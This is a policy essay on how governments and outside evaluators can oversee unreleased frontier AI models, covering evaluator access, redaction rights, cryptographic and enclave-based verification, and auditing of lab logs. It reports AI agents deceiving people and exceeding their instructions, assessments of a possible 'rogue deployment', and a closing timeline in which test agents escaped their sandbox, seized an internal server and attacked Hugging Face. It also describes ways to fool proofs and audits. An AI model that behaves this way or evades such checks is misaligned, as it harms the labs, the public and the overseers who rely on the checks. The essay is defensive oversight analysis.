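Anthropic's public reports still lack several things that a confidential report should include. The February summary of safeguards describes human review of code as mandatory but does not give the number of changes people reviewed. Anthropic also removed an appendix from the public version. Neither the February nor the August report treats cyberattacks as one of its main catastrophic risks, although California's definition explicitly includes them. The August report came out on the 14th and covered events only up to 15 July. A month's delay is reasonable for a public document, but officials may need to know about a new model much sooner.

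The August report also shows why a lab should explain its confidence as well as its rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. An official should ask the lab what it will measure instead, and by when. Delaney and colleagues suggest several measures that don't have the same upper limit, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that models design.

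## Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models

Officials have more reason to believe a lab's report if someone outside the lab has tested the model it describes. Evaluators may not need the lab's help to test a public model. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no involvement from their developers, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Testing an unreleased model requires the lab's cooperation, so the evaluator and the lab first have to agree on when to test, how much the evaluator sees, how to prevent leaks, and who decides what the public learns.

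### Testing before release or before internal use

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this can be too late. Buyers run most of the risk with a car or a toy, but METR saw three serious dangers that can arise while an AI model is still inside the lab. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended, for example by sabotaging research. METR therefore asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. Since the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, it also wanted labs to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

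Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Testing before release is still worthwhile. It can catch ways for customers to misuse a model, and evaluators can't try the safeguards that customers will face until that stage. Tests done before internal use also go out of date because the lab keeps training the model, so evaluators will probably have to test again later.

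Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is an obvious time for the early test. A lab that finished such a model every four months and waited 14 days each time would go without the newest model's help on that research about 11% of the time. Two weeks is enough to run many capability tests, but not to examine how a lab controls its models. METR's *Updates* lists two tests of internal monitoring systems in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, that took three weeks each. Evaluators could examine monitoring and permissions year-round and keep the two weeks for testing the model itself.

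Some internal work can start before the wait ends, and some behaviour appears only once a model is in use, as happened with Mythos Preview. Evaluators would therefore need to return after a month or so, when there are records of what the model did.

### What each depth of access reveals

Early evaluators could usually do little more than send a model questions and read its answers, which is called black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying on it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from RUSI, they warned that auditors who know nothing about a model's design may misread why it behaves as it does. The report divides access into three levels: black-box; grey-box, which adds partial access to the model's internals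 and more documentation; and white-box, which gives access to everything.

**Querying the model** can prove that it has an ability, because one successful attempt is enough, but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt might have worked. It is also weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could be 0.3%, which would mean 1,500 bad sessions a quarter for a lab that runs 500,000. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which may be false if it can tell the difference.

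**Seeing the model's full reasoning** can show evaluators that it suspected a test or decided to cheat. Most current models work through a hard problem in words before answering, and a summary of that text may leave these signs out. In early 2026, METR found that the most advanced models at four labs needed written reasoning to solve hard problems, so reading it was likely to work as a check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this finding rested partly on information about the models' architecture and on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator who doesn't know how the lab trained the reasoning can't tell how much to trust it.

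**Seeing the model's internal workings** means having access to its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Even partial access can let an evaluator fine-tune the model, which can remove its refusals and show what it could do for someone who had stolen it. Activations may show that a model has recognised a test even if it never writes this down. But researchers can interpret only part of what they find in the activations, so finding nothing suspicious doesn't prove that the model has good intentions. The weights also don't show what the lab allows the model to do.

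Company records, such as test results, incident logs and permissions, can show evaluators how the lab uses the model and whether anyone is watching it, as can staff interviews. METR's eleven-week study of research speed at Anthropic relied mainly on such evidence. Querying the models would not have shown whether the company's research had sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Company records are limited because the lab writes them. They omit whatever nobody noticed, and an evaluator who must request each document can ask only for those it knows about.

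Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with much the same access as employees, could search for records themselves. Leaders of several frontier developers endorsed the idea in September 2026. Evaluators may still produce little of value without a clear question to answer, a worry reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. The access they need would depend on the claim. For example, they would need logs to test "our monitor checks 70% of agent sessions" and a version of the model that does not refuse requests to test "the model cannot help make a weapon."

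### The Access–Risk Matrix

Deeper access gives an evaluator more to lose or steal. Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each kind of security failure. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier labs, and Google supported the project. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes little. The table covers five of the matrix's eight kinds of failure, and a dash means the matrix has no rating.

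| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Copying the lab's methods | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Internal workings, read only | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Internal workings, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| System prompts and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
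| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that all access carries some risk, and that access to change a model's internals is the most dangerous. Evaluators seldom need to change the copy that staff use. They can fine-tune a separate copy in a sealed environment and delete it afterwards.

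The ratings measure how much the access helps an attack, not how much damage would follow. Reading a model's weights and reading its test results both score "high" for accidental exposure, but leaked weights would give away the model, while leaked test results might only embarrass the lab. The ratings also don't distinguish released from unreleased models. Querying an unreleased model probably deserves more than "low" for accidental exposure, because its existence may be a secret. The matrix has no row for incident logs or staff interviews, which are among the most useful evidence about internal use, so a lab that used it as a checklist would have to add one.

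Hurel and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger. To prevent theft, a lab can let evaluators examine weights only on its own machines, in an environment that blocks exports, and can log every session. To protect its methods, it can give each evaluator only the access a particular test requires. Passwords should expire automatically, and contracts should require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on a file-sharing network.

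Evaluators also need to protect information about the models they test. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers testing it see its answers. It trains staff with mock questioning and warns them about calendar entries visible outside meeting rooms. It also tells them not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because this can reveal who has it. Attackers still stole a key that METR used to reach public models earlier in 2026, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Keeping the weights and training recipe on the lab's premises means that an evaluator cannot lose them.

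The labs want further safeguards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks in which they worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. The proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer is reasonable when evaluators use a computer that holds the weights, but would undermine a private interview with an engineer. The second restriction would do little harm if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, no evaluator could compare several labs in the same period, and experienced evaluators are scarce.

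### Who may redact and who may edit

A lab can have a good reason to redact passages from an evaluator's report, but never to change the evaluator's conclusions. In 2023, METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Labs have since conceded more in principle. In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A third said that the information labs consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

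When METR studied research speed at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

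That reason is a proper security claim because it names who would benefit and how. But it covers so much that readers have to take METR's word for the result. The redaction statement makes this tolerable by showing readers how much they are relying on trust. It would be more useful if it also included which way the missing evidence pointed. A sentence such as "the redacted evidence made the speed-up look larger" would reveal no method, and would stop a lab from secretly removing only the unfavorable evidence.

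A contract can let a lab review an evaluator's report without controlling its conclusions. The lab may point out errors, but the evaluator decides whether to correct them. The lab may remove particular facts if it gives a reason for each, and a neutral expert who has seen the full text settles disputes. The report comes out on a fixed date whether or not the lab likes the result. METR has shown that an evaluator can read a lab's private documents and still contradict it in public. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

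### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The fullest trial of these ideas so far covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model about to go on sale, so METR could repeat it on a schedule whether or not anyone released anything. It ran in five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning.
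2. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor changes in response.

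METR assessed whether AI agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months.

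The supporting evidence was mixed. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to succeed or appear to succeed. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. The labs' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

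This is stronger evidence than any single lab could supply, because METR tested the models itself and no company could veto the result. The tests also covered models that the public could not use. But METR was unusually open about the compromises it made to run the tests.

Any company could withdraw silently from the exercise until it approved the use of its information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and the four that remained may have been the ones with the least to hide. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR itself judged what counted as important, and it did not flag the redaction of some vivid supporting details. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also avoided obvious comparisons between companies,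 so a regulator can learn from the report that monitoring varied, but not which company's was worst.

The report was also slow to come out. It was published on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended. If capability doubles every four months, the labs' models could have improved by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. The private reports matter more in this respect because a company can act on them immediately, as could a regulator if it had a right to a copy. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's study of research speed, from August to October, covered only Anthropic.

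### Who pays, and who can say no

METR offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A lab can replace an evaluator, or do without one, with few immediate consequences, but an evaluator can't do this work without access to unreleased models. That dependence can lead an evaluator to soften a report even when no one asks it to.

The pledges of September 2026 were meant to strengthen evaluators' position, but the first results are modest. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Altman's pledge on 12 September to give them the access employees have. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting the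 White House accord. Both can be right because the pledge promised more than the accord, but a pledge gives evaluators little protection if the lab can reinterpret it two months later.

Evaluators also depend on whoever funds them. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work and would have to replace if an offended lab withdrew it. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can survive without the labs' money. But few others have donors on that scale, and donors can lose interest.

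AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would let labs pay evaluators, but never on terms that depend on the findings. The letter also says that labs should not own, govern or have other significant business with their evaluators, and that each lab should admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. These rules remove the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year still has an incentive to please the lab, even if this year's fee is fixed. A lab could weaken that incentive by signing contracts for several years at a time. A better solution would be for labs to pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the evaluators.

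### Auditors with legal rights

A statute could deal with both consent and payment, but no existing rule does. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to documents, but they will not have to test models. Amodei's proposal to write embedded evaluators into law would go further if it gave them rights that a lab could not withdraw.

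Three rights for outside evaluators would matter most for unreleased models. The evaluator could test the strongest model that any employee uses, at a time the evaluator chooses. It could publish its conclusions with only the redactions a neutral party has approved. Only a regulator could dismiss it. Rights are better than invitations because a company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no customers to reassure and so has little reason to invite evaluators.

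The main objection to requiring access by law is that companies, which privately told METR about incidents for its report, might tell an auditor less if each admission could lead to a fine. The law can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, but it probably can't remove it. A second objection is the shortage of qualified people. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence, and a legal mandate would not improve the tests. It could even keep weak tests in use if lawmakers wrote them into the statute. A law that guarantees access but lets evaluators choose their methods would avoid this.

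## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

A legal right to test a model, even a strong one, brings outsiders close to a lab's secrets, but overseers can answer some questions without getting that close. To find out whether an unreleased model passes a safety test, for example, an overseer needs an answer it can trust but doesn't need the model itself. Cryptography and specialised chips can now provide some of these answers, and several companies have tried these methods on a small scale.

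### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that enforce agreed rules about who can learn what, when, and how they may use it. Some examples are older than computers, such as the secret ballot, which reveals the total but not who voted for whom. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it.

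Ordinary documents are a poor way to prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Anyone who receives a copy can pass it on, and a document tends to reveal more than the fact in question. A bar that checks a customer's age on a driving licence, for example, also sees the address. The customer could cut out the birth date and show only that, but nobody would believe it was genuine. A trusted inspector could read the whole document instead, but could then misuse the information.

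Trask, Bluemke and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter. The last column shows how each part applies to a test of an unreleased model.

| Part | A letter | A test of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of inputs | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the lab never sees the questions |
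| Privacy of outputs | The writer leaves out anything the reader shouldn't learn | The result is a score that doesn't reveal how the lab built the model |
| Verification of inputs | A signature shows who wrote it | Evidence shows that the model under test is the one staff use |
| Verification of outputs | A wax seal shows that nobody has altered it | Evidence shows that the agreed test ran correctly |
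| Control of the flow | The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination | Nobody can change the test or its audience without the agreed approvals |

Keeping information private normally makes it harder to verify, because people trust a fact more when they can see where it came from. The tools below reduce that conflict. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), they could let a small organisation audit information it cannot access.

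### Commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a second file that matches. A lab that sends an overseer the fingerprint of a model's weights has made a cryptographic commitment to them. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the lab later presents a tamer model as the one its staff used in March, its fingerprint won't match the one the overseer holds.

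A lab can commit to a large set of records with a Merkle tree. It takes the fingerprint of each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until only one is left. To prove that a particular record was among a million, the lab gives the overseer that record and about 20 fingerprints (2^20 is roughly a million). The overseer uses them to recalculate the final fingerprint.

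Commitments are quick to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the intermediate values in one run of a model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, a system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The overseer has to trust the hash function and whoever keeps the dated fingerprint, so the lab shouldn't be the only one with a copy. A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since that date, but not that it was true. It can also leak a short answer. If a record says only "yes" or "no", anyone can take the fingerprint of both words and see which one matches, so the lab should add a long random number to each record before taking its fingerprint.

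### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a lab and an evaluator can use one to run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
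2. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the software they agreed to run.
3. The lab uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both through encrypted channels.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
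5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they chose, and shuts down.

The chips lose less than 5% of their speed. People took up most of the time in a 2024 pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests, ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, says the pilot used stand-ins for real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's test. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the computers needed 1 minute and 11 seconds.

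In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that had never been given to a model, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content of local concern. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

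The pilot shows that the procedure works, but the technical report gives no scores, so outsiders learned nothing new from it about the model's safety. The protection was also weaker than the design allows, because the evaluators had to trust Google at several points even though the purpose was to hide the questions from Google. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect, because replacing them would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild every piece of the system software to confirm that it matched its fingerprint. Google's services also signed and checked the attestations on Google's cloud. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to work on them.

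Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already on sale and fitted on one processor. The largest models need many processors working together, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the processors could leak proprietary information.

OpenMined has tried related methods outside AI labs. In 2023 it worked with the video platform Dailymotion on a project of the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), outside researchers studied the effects of algorithms by analyzing private records of which videos people had been shown, without seeing the records. Twitter and LinkedIn took part in similar projects. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

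Anyone who relies on an enclave must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't conspire with whoever runs the machine. The chip's secret must also be protected, because anyone who obtained it could forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on an older generation of AMD server chips that extracts such a secret using software alone.

Physical attacks work on newer chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two from 2025 in which researchers extracted secrets by placing a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Intel (2025) says its technology is not meant to prevent such attacks. *TEE Anchor* notes that a well-guarded data centre resists them better, which helps when the data centre's owner is neutral. But an unreleased model will normally run in a building that the lab controls, where the people with physical access work for the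 organisation under test. An overseer should therefore insist on a neutral site, or on sealed machines that it can inspect.

Even a perfect enclave proves only which program ran. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation doesn't show that the program is correct, so a badly designed test can give an unreliable result with a valid signature. Attestation also doesn't show that the model the lab uploaded is the one its staff use. To address this, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes keeping the attestation with the model when it is in use, so that anyone who queries the model can check that it is the one the auditors tested. A lab could require its internal tools to make the same check.

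### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement is usually that a particular answer came from running weights the lab had already committed to on a particular prompt. The lab runs the model and translates the calculation into a very large set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The verifier checks random combinations of the equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail, but never sees the weights.

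An overseer could use such proofs to stop a lab from swapping models during a test. *NanoZK* (2026) describes an auditor who sends a prompt, receives an answer with a proof, and accepts the answer only if the proof matches the weights the lab committed to. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove that committed weights achieve a stated result on a public dataset. With either system, the lab sees the questions and could train a model on them, so an enclave is better for a test whose questions must stay hidden from the lab.

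The verifier has to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, not a chip maker or the lab. The drawback is the overhead. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype whose code is public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports 41 to 50 times for a system that doesn't hide the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 249 to 341 times for the older zkLLM. These figures use different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking.

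Proof systems can now handle large models. Solberg reports that FlashProve works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and produces a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request. But by default each proof checks only the one token (a word or part of a word) that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, though less strictly. Internal coding agents can run for hours and produce far more text than that. Sable covers whole replies and passages of up to 16,384 tokens, but because it isn't zero-knowledge, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A lab that produced 3,000 proofs a quarter would reach that number in about a year and a half.

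The proofs also describe a slightly different model from the one that normally runs. Labs run models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. FlashProve and Sable therefore use a whole-number version of the model instead. On one standard text dataset, FlashProve's version picked a different next token from the original at 7% to 9% of positions, and Sable's did so at about 14%. A lab could avoid the mismatch by using the whole-number version for its real work, but it would lose some quality.

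Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the mismatch by checking random samples of the original calculation. The default settings accept a reply even if just under half of the computation was wrong. Song justifies this limit by arguing that realistic ways to save money would make more of the computation wrong than that. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The default might be enough for customers who want to know whether they got the model they paid for, but an overseer looking for a small, deliberate change needs the lower limit.

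A more basic weakness is that the proof covers only the weights the lab chooses to commit to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company can present a small model as a large one by filling the extra layers with weights that do almost nothing. The proofs are valid, but the company does only the small model's computation. A lab that wants to look harmless could more simply commit to an old, weak model while its staff use a better one.

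### Joint computation

Several parties can also use secure multi-party computation to calculate a result together without revealing their data to each other. Suppose three labs want a regulator to know the average share of their computing power that goes to internal models. Their shares are 20%, 35% and 50%, and none will tell the others its figure. Each lab splits its figure into three random pieces, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Totals return to 0 after 999, like a clock, so the first lab's pieces, which add up to 1,020, represent 20.

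| | Piece for lab A | Piece for lab B | Piece for lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (20%) | 310 | 455 | 255 |
| Lab B (35%) | 120 | 700 | 215 |
| Lab C (50%) | 640 | 90 | 320 |
| Total that each lab publishes | 70 | 245 | 790 |

The published totals add up to 1,105, which stands for 105, so the average is 35%. Each piece on its own looks like a random number. The labs needed to send only six private messages.

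The method guarantees a correct sum of the numbers the labs submit, but a lab can still submit a false one. To prevent this, the regulator could require each lab to commit to its figure and occasionally check one against the lab's records. With so few labs, the average can also give away one lab's figure. Adding a random error to the published result would make that figure harder to work out, but the error might have to be so large that the average becomes much less useful.

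Joint computation is practical for sums and comparisons but slow for language models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead as significant, and much of the delay comes from messages between the parties. Homomorphic encryption, which lets one party calculate with encrypted data that it can't read, needs fewer messages, but Trask, Bluemke and colleagues note that it requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. For testing a whole model, an enclave can replace these methods with under 5% slowdown, if both sides are willing to trust the chip.

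### Auditing a million runs

Suppose a lab forbids its internal models to change the systems that monitor them. Its models complete a million runs in a quarter, and the lab keeps a log of each one. An auditor could check the rule without reading all the logs or taking any of them away:

1. The lab builds a Merkle tree of the million logs and gives the auditor the final fingerprint.
2. Only then does the auditor draw 3,000 log numbers at random, so the lab can't know in advance which logs to clean up.
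3. The lab opens those 3,000 logs, each with about 20 fingerprints that prove it was in the tree.
4. The auditor reads them on the lab's premises. Alternatively, a program that both sides have approved reads them inside an enclave and reports only how many broke the rule.

The formula for directors' spot checks on approvals applies here too. If 0.1% of the runs broke the rule, an auditor who checks 3,000 randomly chosen runs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.999^3000). A sample of that size is much less likely to catch rarer violations.

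| Forbidden runs among the million | Chance that 3,000 random draws find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

An auditor who finds nothing can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1,000 runs broke the rule. That is reassuring if the danger comes from repeated behaviour, but not if a single act, such as copying the weights, could cause the harm. If the auditor or the program recognises only 80% of forbidden runs, confidence in that limit falls to about 91%.

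Drawing from the riskiest runs is more efficient than drawing from all of them. Suppose there were 100 forbidden runs, all among the 50,000 in which a model had permission to edit monitoring code. Then 3,000 draws from those 50,000 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one forbidden run. The auditor would have to check that the logs recorded permissions correctly, for example by comparing them with the security team's records.

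The lab might also have falsified a log before committing to it. Committing every evening instead of once a quarter would leave less time for this. The lab could also prove that the outputs in the 3,000 sampled logs came from the committed model. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much computing power as a normal run, so proving 0.3% of the runs would take 21% to 29% as much as all million runs did, even if the system could handle runs of that length. Rerunning the 3,000 inside an enclave would take only about 0.3% as much. The rerun outputs wouldn't match exactly because of rounding, so the auditor would need a rule for how much difference to accept.

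### Runs that the lab never logged

These probabilities apply only to the million runs in the tree. If the lab made another 10,000 runs without logging them, and all the forbidden runs were among those, the auditor would find none of them even after reading every log. The cryptographic checks would still pass, because they cover only the runs the lab logged.

Accounting for computing power can show whether a lab had enough capacity for unlogged runs. Suppose the lab has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.84 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. If the logs account for 19 million and maintenance and idle time for 2 million, 0.84 million chip-hours are missing, or about 4%. If the average logged run used 19 chip-hours, the missing hours would be enough for about 44,000 more runs of that size. The auditor can then ask the lab to explain the gap.

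The comparison works only if the auditor knows how many chips the lab has, including those it rents. Purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use can help establish the number. The count must include every chip, even those assigned to customers, because the lab could otherwise use them for secret work. The lab could also hide missing hours by recording that logged runs took longer than they did. Rerunning and timing a sample of those runs would expose this. A zero-knowledge proof would not, because Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof for a large model doesn't show that the lab did the computation a large model needs.

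Accounting will always leave small gaps, and a few hours on a few chips may be enough for one dangerous run. It therefore limits how much work a lab can hide, but reveals little about how harmful that work was. It would be most useful against a large secret programme, such as months of automated AI research on an undisclosed model. Anthropic suggests that cryptographic proofs could also help verify whether labs are keeping to an agreed pace of AI development. This would work only with a reliable count of chips.

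### Questions that nobody asked

The tools in this section provide evidence only about the properties they test. AVERI's prompts in the Gemini pilot covered hazards such as weapons and self-harm, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether the model would sabotage a training run. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview likewise missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

People with wide access can notice things they weren't looking for. An evaluator who reads logs to check one rule may see that a model has been using another team's password. An enclave that reports only the number of violations would hide this by design. The more a system limits what overseers learn, the more they depend on choosing the right questions beforehand.

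The lab also has a say in which questions are answered. In the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, no code runs until both sides approve it. This protects the lab's secrets, but it also lets the lab refuse an awkward test. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues make the related point that these tools will enforce any flow of information, whether or not it serves the people it affects. A law could let a neutral expert overrule a refusal that doesn't protect a real secret.

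These tools are therefore best for routine quarterly questions, such as whether the model under test is the one in use. That would leave embedded evaluators, with their broader access, more time to look for problems that nobody has thought of. Commitments can also help with questions that come up later. If an accident in June reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, an auditor can search the March logs for it, and the lab can't have rewritten them since. The lab has to keep the logs, though, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted file from its fingerprint.

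## Investigating an incident caused by an unreleased model

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and never meant to release, so no customer or academic had seen how it behaved. Outsiders know what happened from OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face's records, and a short investigation that OpenAI invited.

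### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that apply to customers to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on machines that were supposed to have no internet access but could still fetch software from a server inside OpenAI. The agents found flaws in that server and used the server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

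| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the server | An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and to agents' messages, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the server offline |
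| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests | Leaders of incident response were unaware of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected | OpenAI still did not suspect its own models |
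| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym | OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials | Both realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | The public |

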